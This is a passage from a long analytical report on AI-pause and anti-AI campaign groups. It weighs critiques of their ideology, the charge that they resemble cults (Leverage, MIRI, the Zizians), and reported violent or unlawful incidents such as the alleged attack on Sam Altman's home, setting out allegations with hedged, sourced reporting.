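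Loi and colleagues make a stronger case about false precision. Gamblers can learn a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but nobody can do that with superintelligence. Surveys of AI researchers therefore collect personal judgements, which start to look like data once somebody multiplies them by billions of future lives. ControlAI's 10% chance of winning a ban, for example, is a guess by its own account. But refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty, and governments often have to make decisions about unprecedented dangers. Loi and colleagues make a personal judgement themselves when they call it comparably plausible that human rights violations could weaken democracy, wreck cooperation between countries and so leave humanity unable to deal with threats to its survival. They suspect a bias against such complicated risks but admit that this needs more research.

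The last weakness Loi and colleagues identify is an illusion of neutrality. A calculation that adds up lives leaves out dignity and justice because it has no good way to include them, yet a programme to prevent extinction seems neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction. Loi and colleagues accept the simple moral claim that future people matter, but they distinguish it from this method.

They also suspect that longtermist ethics is convenient for AI companies. It focuses, they write, on risks "that don't threaten current business models or investor returns", so companies can pay for safety research and avoid accountability for present harms. As evidence they compare job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI on one day in August 2025, which listed more research posts on speculative dangers than on effects on society. One day's vacancies at two companies are weak evidence, though the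 suspicion is reasonable. It doesn't apply to calls for a halt to AI development, because a halt would threaten those companies' business models more than any rule on bias or transparency.

Loi and colleagues want assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights, investigations of concrete cases such as discrimination and data centres, and a say in decisions for the people affected. Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies is closer to this programme than to MIRI's.

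### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

In a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI", and a 2010 book of the same name, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil felt trapped in slow and mortal bodies, and expected intelligent machines to create a better world that people could enter by copying their minds into computers. Geraci also spent time among researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and argued that such promises helped the field gain prestige and funding.

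He still thinks money matters. He told the Associated Press, in a story that Value The Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* reposted, that the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money" twenty years ago, but that Sam Altman now has a financial incentive to say AGI is close.

The campaigners match only half of the pattern Geraci found among enthusiasts. They believe the end may be near, but most promise no perfect world afterwards. PauseAI's members want ordinary life to continue. Yudkowsky is closer to the pattern, since he is a transhumanist who hopes humanity will one day build a friendly superintelligence. Torres's phrase "clash of eschatologies" describes Yudkowsky's disagreement with Andreessen well, but it does not fit the movement's ordinary volunteers.

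Scholars of religion mean different things by the comparison. In August 2026 several of them discussed AI on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and public life. One contributor, Van Geuns, used the term "AI secular religion" neutrally to guide research, proposing it as "an anchoring term for where to look" when people expect miracles from a new age. Torres uses it as a criticism. Another essay on the site, *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), quotes Torres as blaming "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that religion provides. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

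*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own arguments to religion. It argues that almost everything Gebru and Torres say about the bundle echoes older theological disputes over postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age on earth. If a reader can find religious ancestors for both the believers and their accusers, that ancestry can't count heavily against either.

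An apocalyptic style is some evidence about whether a warning is true, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. Suppose one in ten warnings of catastrophe is right, and 80% of the false warnings and 40% of the true ones have an apocalyptic style. Out of 1,000 warnings, 720 would be false and apocalyptic, and 40 would be true and apocalyptic. A warning in that style would then have about a 5% chance of being right, compared with 10% for all warnings. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the gap between true and false warnings may be smaller because people with a genuine catastrophe to report also tend to sound urgent.

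Every past prophecy of the end of the world has failed, but that doesn't help much either, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Warnings of smaller disasters are a better test, and their record is mixed. Epidemiologists correctly predicted a pandemic, but the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s was wrong.

A story with a deadline, a great danger and a small group who understand it attracts people and keeps them busy whether or not it is true, so believers' conviction is weak evidence for the danger. Better evidence has to come from the technical argument, which is older than most of the bundle. In 1960, before extropianism, rationalism or effective altruism existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more efficient, "the catastrophe" of their dominance would come nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*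 recounts.

### One ideology and many allies

A single ideology probably doesn't hold the campaigns together, because many of their allies plainly share none of its premises. Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon all signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Teachers, actors and Christian leaders endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose central idea, that humans should stay in charge, is close to the opposite of transhumanism.

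The marches also draw a mix of groups. Michaël Trazzi, who had fasted outside Google DeepMind, announced a San Francisco march for 21 March 2026, starting at Anthropic's office. Anthropic had just dropped its promise to pause. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) expected about 140 people. He listed Nate Soares of MIRI, David Krueger of Evitable and a Berkeley professor, along with people from PauseAI, the boycott campaign QuitGPT and Humans First, whose chair helped lead the Tea Party. The marchers wanted company heads to say whether they would stop developing new models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same.

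A narrow demand like that lets people join without sharing a worldview. The novelist Robin Sloan went on a second march in July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), he says he came because the demand was so precise and would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general.

In its proposal for a permanent ban, Stop AI cites extinction, mass job loss and "many other problems". Its tactics also come from outside the AI safety world. Morgan traces its civil disobedience to the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with the insider approach of people who work with laboratories and think tanks. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems and the firms behind them, includes the pause letter, Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike and Google employees' opposition to a Pentagon contract among its cases.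 The study categorizes actions, so it can't show whether the people involved think alike.

The best remaining argument for a shared ideology is that signatories are easier to diversify than organisers. FLI wrote the superintelligence statement and collected the names, and Trazzi comes from the AI safety community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a gap between insiders, who make carefully hedged demands, and a much angrier public that dislikes AI for other reasons. The people who choose the wording and control most of the money still come disproportionately from effective altruism and rationalism.

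Even among the organisers, Gebru and Torres's account fits some groups better than others. It fits MIRI best, because MIRI's founder holds several of the seven beliefs and has written about them for decades. It fits FLI's origins fairly well. It fits PauseAI US and ControlAI less well, since their leaders now attack effective altruism or its largest funder, and it hardly fits Pull the Plug at all.

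The allies have also put off deciding whether superintelligence should ever be built, a question that a shared ideology would have settled. If researchers found a reliable way to control it, Yudkowsky would want humanity to build it eventually, and FLI's statement would allow it once the public agreed. Stop AI would still want a permanent ban, and the actors' union would still want to protect jobs.

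## What insiders' accounts and criminal cases show about the charge of being a cult

Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the fear of AI a cult. He placed it in a long Western tradition of sects that expect the end of the world, and added that California is famous for its cults, some of which have ended in deaths. His evidence was that believers predicted an apocalypse and proposed extreme measures to prevent it. He didn't name a leader or describe any control over members.

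Critics and reporters have used the word "cult" for groups of very different sizes. Andreessen was describing a belief that millions of people share. Émile Torres has called effective altruism, a movement of thousands, "sort of a cult", according to Transformer, yet Torres also supports Stop AI, which fits Andreessen's description at least as well. Reporters mostly use the word for the Zizians, a handful of people from the edge of the rationalist scene whom the authorities link to six deaths.

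### What scholars mean by a cult

Many sociologists of religion avoid the word "cult". James Richardson argued in 1993 that popular use had made it so negative that scholars should drop it, and many now write "new religious movement" instead. Eileen Barker gave them another reason for caution when she studied the Unification Church, whose followers outsiders called Moonies, in the 1970s and 1980s. Newspapers then said that the church brainwashed recruits, but about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops in London did not join, and most of those who joined left within about two years.

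Scholars who still use the word "cult" mostly study groups that harm their members. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed people after their indoctrination in Communist China, wrote in 1981 that a cult has a leader whom followers come to worship, a programme of coercive persuasion, and people at the top who exploit members. The sociologist Janja Lalich, a former member of a tightly controlled Marxist party in California, described how a demanding belief system and constant supervision narrow people's choices until leaving seems impossible.

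This work suggests four signs an outsider can look for: a leader whom nobody may question, control over members' daily lives, isolation from outsiders, and difficulty leaving. Each is a matter of degree, and plenty of start-ups and army units show some of them. Expecting a catastrophe is not one of the signs. Lalich does look for an all-embracing belief system, but many religions and political parties have one too.

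### Leverage Research and MIRI

Zoe Curzi worked from 2017 to 2019 at Leverage Research, a Bay Area nonprofit that studied psychology and social change. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, and it organised some of the first effective altruism conferences. In October 2021 Curzi published an account of her time there, in which she wrote that staff expected Anders to work out a complete theory of the mind, and expected to use it to gain enough power to save the world. By her account, they spent long hours "debugging" one another, which meant probing for hidden mental blocks. Supervisors debugged their own subordinates, so the people who judged her work also knew her private fears. Factions came to suspect one another of planting demons in their minds. She wrote that when the organisation broke up, she was pressured to sign an agreement about what former members would say, and that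 she suffered symptoms of trauma long afterwards.

By this account Leverage showed all four signs to some extent. Anders apologised publicly to Curzi, and Leverage held an inquiry, in which some former members reported serious harm and others said they had gained a great deal. Another former member published a long defence of the project. Leverage mainly studied psychology and never campaigned for a halt to AI, so the case is evidence about the social scene that some campaigners came from.

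Curzi's account prompted Jessica Taylor to write her own, which is more relevant to the campaign groups because it concerns MIRI. Taylor was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, years before it began to campaign. She wrote that the institute became so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask what their colleagues were working on. She also wrote that people around her talked constantly about the end of the world and the terrible power of ideas. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode in which she believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she spent time in hospital.

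The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that much of the harm came from a separate circle of Taylor's friends, who used psychedelic drugs and encouraged one another to distrust ordinary thinking. People from that circle disputed his account. Outsiders can't settle the argument, because the same few dozen people worked, lived and took drugs together. Taylor's account is good evidence that secrecy and fear made MIRI an unhealthy place for at least one employee. It's weaker evidence that MIRI was a cult, because people leave without losing their place in the field. Luke Muehlhauser and Evan Hubinger, for example, both went on to influential posts at Anthropic.

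In March 2023 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published Ellen Huet's investigation of the wider scene. Eight women alleged sexual harassment or abuse and said the community had often played it down. Huet also retold Taylor's story. Some rationalists replied that the community had already barred several of the men from its events. That is some evidence against the cult charge, since closed sects tend to protect their abusers, but barring men after the harm is only a modest achievement. PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI did not yet exist in their present form when most of these events took place.

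Ozy Brennan, the critic of the TESCREAL concept, belongs to the rationalist scene and asked in a 2025 *Asterisk* essay why so many of these groups had formed in it. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen and interviewed people who had been in or near some of them. The rationalists' founding essays promise that people can learn to think far better than their neighbours, and Brennan thought this attracted people who wanted to be taught how. Many rationalists also take strange arguments seriously enough to act on them. In Brennan's account, groups tended to go wrong when members depended on one another for work, housing and friends, lost touch with everyone else, and spent their days analysing one another's minds. A practical task gave a group some protection, because members could see from its results whether the work was going well. If Brennan is right, campaign groups are safer than most, because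 their volunteers hear what strangers think when they phone lawmakers' offices.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their leader. An anonymous rationalist coined the name in a warning that also called them a cult. Those given the label deny having a leader or being a group. LaSota, a computer engineer, moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists. She later accused MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, of discriminating against transgender women and ignoring the suffering of animals. The center stopped inviting her to its events. In 2019 she and three others protested in robes and masks outside one of its retreats, and police arrested them.

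LaSota's associates lived together on boats and later in trailers and converted trucks in Vallejo, California. They practised a form of sleep deprivation that they thought would free the mind, and two of them broke off contact with old friends. This behaviour is much closer to Lifton's description than anything reported about a campaign group.

| Place and date | What prosecutors allege | State of the case |
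|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, November 2022 | members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot one of them dead | two members face trial in January 2027 for their companion's death |
| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko and others killed her parents | murder charges since June 2026; Zajko denies them |
| Vallejo, January 2025 | an associate killed Lind to stop him testifying | murder charge, awaiting trial |
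| Coventry, Vermont, January 2025 | a member fired on Border Patrol agents; agent David Maland and another member died | not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty; pretrial hearing in September 2026 |
| Frostburg, Maryland, February 2025 | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank trespassed and carried guns illegally | trial postponed; LaSota also denies a federal gun charge |

No jury has yet reached a verdict on any of the killings. Early in 2026, seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial (WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, 2026). One of them left a Maryland jail on bail in February (Scolforo and Whittle, *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*, 2026). In March a judge agreed to have experts assess whether LaSota was fit to stand trial.

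Much remains unresolved in the Pennsylvania case. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged* (2026) reports that Zajko had fallen out with her parents and allegedly bought a gun and disposable phones in the weeks before they died. A camera recorded two people arriving at the house and a voice saying "Mom", and Zajko was the couple's only child. Investigators say that shell casings from the house matched a gun fired at her home in Vermont, and that they found her list of mistakes, such as leaving the casings behind. The district attorney conceded, "we don't have a smoking gun". He believes Zajko did not act alone, but nobody else faces charges over these deaths.

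Zajko said the accusation was false in a 20-page handwritten letter that her lawyer released in April 2025, according to CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*. She has also suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*).

Critics of the rationalists can fairly point out that the Zizians' ideas came from that community. LaSota read LessWrong closely, and the group drew on a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised. The man accused of killing Lind addressed a long statement to Yudkowsky from jail, saying he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that criminals should not gain an audience through their crimes.

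But the rationalists' institutions had shut LaSota out before anyone died, and the group regarded MIRI as an enemy. The group did not campaign for a pause or a ban, and no prosecutor has linked it to an organisation that does. Its members cared about animal rights and gender identity at least as much as AI, so their alleged crimes are weak evidence of what fear of AI does to people.

### The campaign groups by the same four signs

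Set beside Leverage and the Zizians, the protest groups look loose and quarrelsome.

| Sign | Leverage, in Curzi's account | Zizians, in press and police accounts | PauseAI and Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestionable leader | staff relied on Anders's theories | LaSota, though members deny it | Stop AI elected a new leader and says it removed both founders |
| Control of daily life | bosses ran psychological sessions | shared homes, sleep deprivation | none reported, though some leaders gave up jobs or studies |
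| Isolation | factions, secrecy | some members dropped old friends | public forums, marches with other causes |
| Cost of leaving | pressure to sign an agreement | unclear | people leave and start rival groups |

Anyone can join PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, but PauseAI vets volunteers before they take on a role. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune "I kicked them out" about Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the founders of Stop AI. A leader who can expel people for disagreeing over tactics has real power, but the two men were able to set up their own group. Stop AI says that it in turn removed both men in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

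Its members also take part in other political movements, which cult leaders rarely encourage. Morgan (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, met the founders at a protest about Palestine. Morgan later went with Kaufmyn to a rally against the Trump administration's immigration policy.

The charge of being a cult fits better in two respects. Members believe that the stakes are nearly infinite and time is short, which makes any sacrifice look reasonable, and people who are exhausting themselves may hide it. Reichstadter went 30 days without food. Stop AI's organisers now take advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, who try to prevent this kind of damage by building mutual care into a protest group. The organisers began taking this advice only after a crisis.

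MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, also has unusual standing, and the arguments MIRI makes in public are largely his. But its staff publish treaty proposals that anyone can criticise, and many people on LessWrong tell him he is wrong. People at research institutes often defer to a clever founder, which by itself is a poor reason to call an institute a cult.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner is the campaign groups' most troubling case, because he was a founder. In November 2025 he walked out of a Stop AI planning meeting, apparently angry that the group was softening its message. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When its leader, Matthew Hall, refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, the group expelled him, and he disappeared with his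 bicycle and camping gear.

Accounts of what he threatened differ. Callers told the police that he meant to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to Fortune, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI said at the time that he had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, Transformer reported. Members told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat and one of them had called the police as a precaution. No attack followed, no court has tested the allegations, and nobody had found him by July 2026.

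Stop AI expelled its founder, Kirchner, warned the police and the companies it was protesting against, and told the public what had happened. A cult in Lifton's sense would be unlikely to do this. PauseAI and Torres also condemned him. Stop AI's conduct before the crisis is harder to defend. Its members had carried a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All", and friends said that Kirchner had become consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Kaufmyn could see that he was depressed and wanted to help, but found him guarded. Remmelt Ellen, who advises Stop AI, asked activists to stop claiming that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

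Hall had already been moving the group away from that message, because he thought that people who are too frightened shut down. So the members trying to calm things were in charge, and the man who allegedly turned violent was angry with them for it. Fear of AI may have helped make him ill, or an illness may have made him fixate on AI. His friends can't tell which, and nobody has heard his side.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

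On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It hit a security gate, and guards put out the fire. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas. They allege that less than an hour later he tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill everyone inside. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that he was holding a jug of kerosene when police arrested him there.

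The man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home was allegedly carrying a document that warned of "impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, reports that he wrote that he must lead by example if he was to urge others to kill. The state has charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard and with attempted arson, charges that carry between 19 years and life in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. He also faces federal charges over the device.

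Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that his lawyer, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis, and that his parents say he had never harmed anyone and had recently become unwell. In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not asking for that. Ward said he had been acutely psychotic. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge set the preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. The FBI calls the attack planned and targeted. Both descriptions could be true, since a person can plan an attack while psychotic.

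His known involvement in the campaign groups was slight. He joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence and that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many peaceful campaigners write such things, and the line looks sinister only because of what he allegedly did later. Elmore said that he had held no role and had taken part only in the public server, which PauseAI US does not use for organising.

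He also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack. The rule kept him from discussing violence on the forum, but it also meant that nobody there saw what he did next. Groups that run public forums have no good solution to this problem. They can't investigate every stranger who asks an odd question, and allowing talk of violence in order to monitor it would bring more of it to the forum.

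In the blog post he wrote afterwards, Altman didn't blame the campaign groups. He suggested that a critical *New Yorker* profile of him might have played a part, and wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Like most commentators that week, he was guessing about a man he had never met.

### John Sherman and Wynd Kaufmyn

Some people in the movement have talked about violence without committing any. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a group that advocates regulation, hired John Sherman, host of the podcast For Humanity, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him soon afterwards, when it came out that he had once said the "proper reaction" to the risks was to burn down AI laboratories. Transformer reported that by the end of 2025 Sherman had started his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

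The center deserves credit for acting quickly, and some blame for hiring a well-known broadcaster without checking his past broadcasts. The episode also fits the cult charge poorly, because Sherman lost his job but kept his audience and went on working for the same cause.

Kaufmyn broke the law without violence. On 22 February 2025 she and other members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's offices and sat down outside. They refused a police offer to let them continue on the pavement nearby. Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, argued at her trial that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for her. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours in June 2026, and that the judge then dismissed one, interfering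 with a business, on free speech grounds.

She got 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* describes her as probably the first person jailed for a protest against AI. The jury decided whether the danger legally excused the blockade, but nobody had asked the jurors to decide whether the danger is real.

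Kaufmyn's case belongs to the long history of civil disobedience, in which people openly break a minor law and accept the penalty. She sat in front of a door, while Moreno-Gama is accused of trying to burn people, so grouping them together as anti-AI criminals would hide the most important difference between them.

### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped the field's funding, thinks the groups share responsibility for the violence even though they forbid it. She told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" without anyone calling for an attack. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left, though Weiss-Blatt agrees that Elmore never advocates violence in it. The groups' codes of conduct don't address her argument, which is about the mood this talk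 creates.

The argument has some force. If a few identifiable people were about to kill everyone, many moral traditions would permit violence to stop them, so campaigners who make this claim also need to explain why it doesn't justify violence. They have good answers. Killing an executive wouldn't stop the other companies, and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI expects even milder lawbreaking to provoke "an immune response" from the public. But a frightened 20-year-old may hear the warning far more often than these answers.

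Torres, a fierce critic of the AI safety community's ideology, made a similar prediction in 2025, warning that people in the community might start to talk about force. Torres saw the danger in the ideology and mostly blamed Yudkowsky. Yet the first member of the movement accused of planning an attack on a company was Kirchner of Stop AI, the group Torres supported.

Mauro Lubrano, who warned against conflating lawful campaigners with violent extremists, thinks it would be wrong to blame the groups' mere existence for attacks, and he recommends engaging with them. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI makes a similar but more practical argument, that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

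Lubrano expects AI to become a more prominent cause of political violence if demands for accountability go unmet, according to the Guardian report on Formosa Deportiva. He cited an attack in September 2026 on Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, where vandals broke windows and painted "burn the data centers". The same report mentions gunshots fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre, and sabotage by far-left or anarchist groups in France and Germany. The reported motives in these cases concerned data centres and the climate, and the report doesn't connect them with extinction. So opposition to AI can turn violent without the doctrine that Weiss-Blatt blames.

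Weiss-Blatt's argument and Lubrano's can both be right. To use invented numbers, if 10 million people took the warnings very seriously and the warnings pushed one in 5 million of them into violence, there would be two attackers. The warnings would have caused the violence, as Weiss-Blatt argues, even though almost nobody who heeds them is dangerous, as Lubrano argues.

It wouldn't follow that campaigners should keep quiet. Doctors warn about epidemics even though some frightened people attack strangers during them. A warning about extinction would be worth far more than the harm in the example, but only if the danger is real. Campaigners can reduce the harm without giving up the claim by not naming a year for extinction, repeating their reasons against violence as often as they repeat the warning, and looking after members in mental distress. But Jacob Coxon's warning gave PauseAI its best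 week for sign-ups, so calmer language would probably bring it fewer volunteers.

### Too few cases and no count

Every account above reached the public because something had gone badly wrong. Curzi and Taylor wrote because they had suffered, journalists wrote about the Zizians because people had died, and Brennan began with groups that were already notorious. Hundreds of shared houses in the Bay Area have had no serious trouble, and nobody investigates them. Their absence from the record makes the scene look more dangerous than it is. Shame and confidentiality agreements have the opposite effect, because they keep some bad cases hidden.

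Nobody knows how many people belong to the scene, so a list of breakdowns is hard to interpret. Suppose that 2,000 people, most of them in their twenties and thirties, moved in these circles for ten years. Among young adults, the rate of first psychotic episodes is on the order of one in 2,000 per year, so about ten of these people would have had one even if the community had no effect. A journalist who interviewed all ten could write a disturbing and accurate article without showing that the community caused any of the episodes.

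The same calculation looks worse for Stop AI than for PauseAI. About 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference after Kaufmyn's conviction. If the group has a few dozen active members, one founder who allegedly turned violent is a high rate, though a single case could easily be chance. Anyone can join PauseAI's server, and one user with 34 messages among thousands would be a very low rate.

Barker could draw solid conclusions about the Unification Church because she counted the people who attended its workshops and left without joining. Nobody has made a similar count for the rationalists or the campaign groups, or compared them with climate campaigners, evangelical churches or first-year doctoral students, who are also young, earnest and overworked. If PauseAI and Stop AI published how many people use their forums, and how many their moderators have warned or banned for talk of violence,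 outsiders could at least work out whether Moreno-Gama's question was common.
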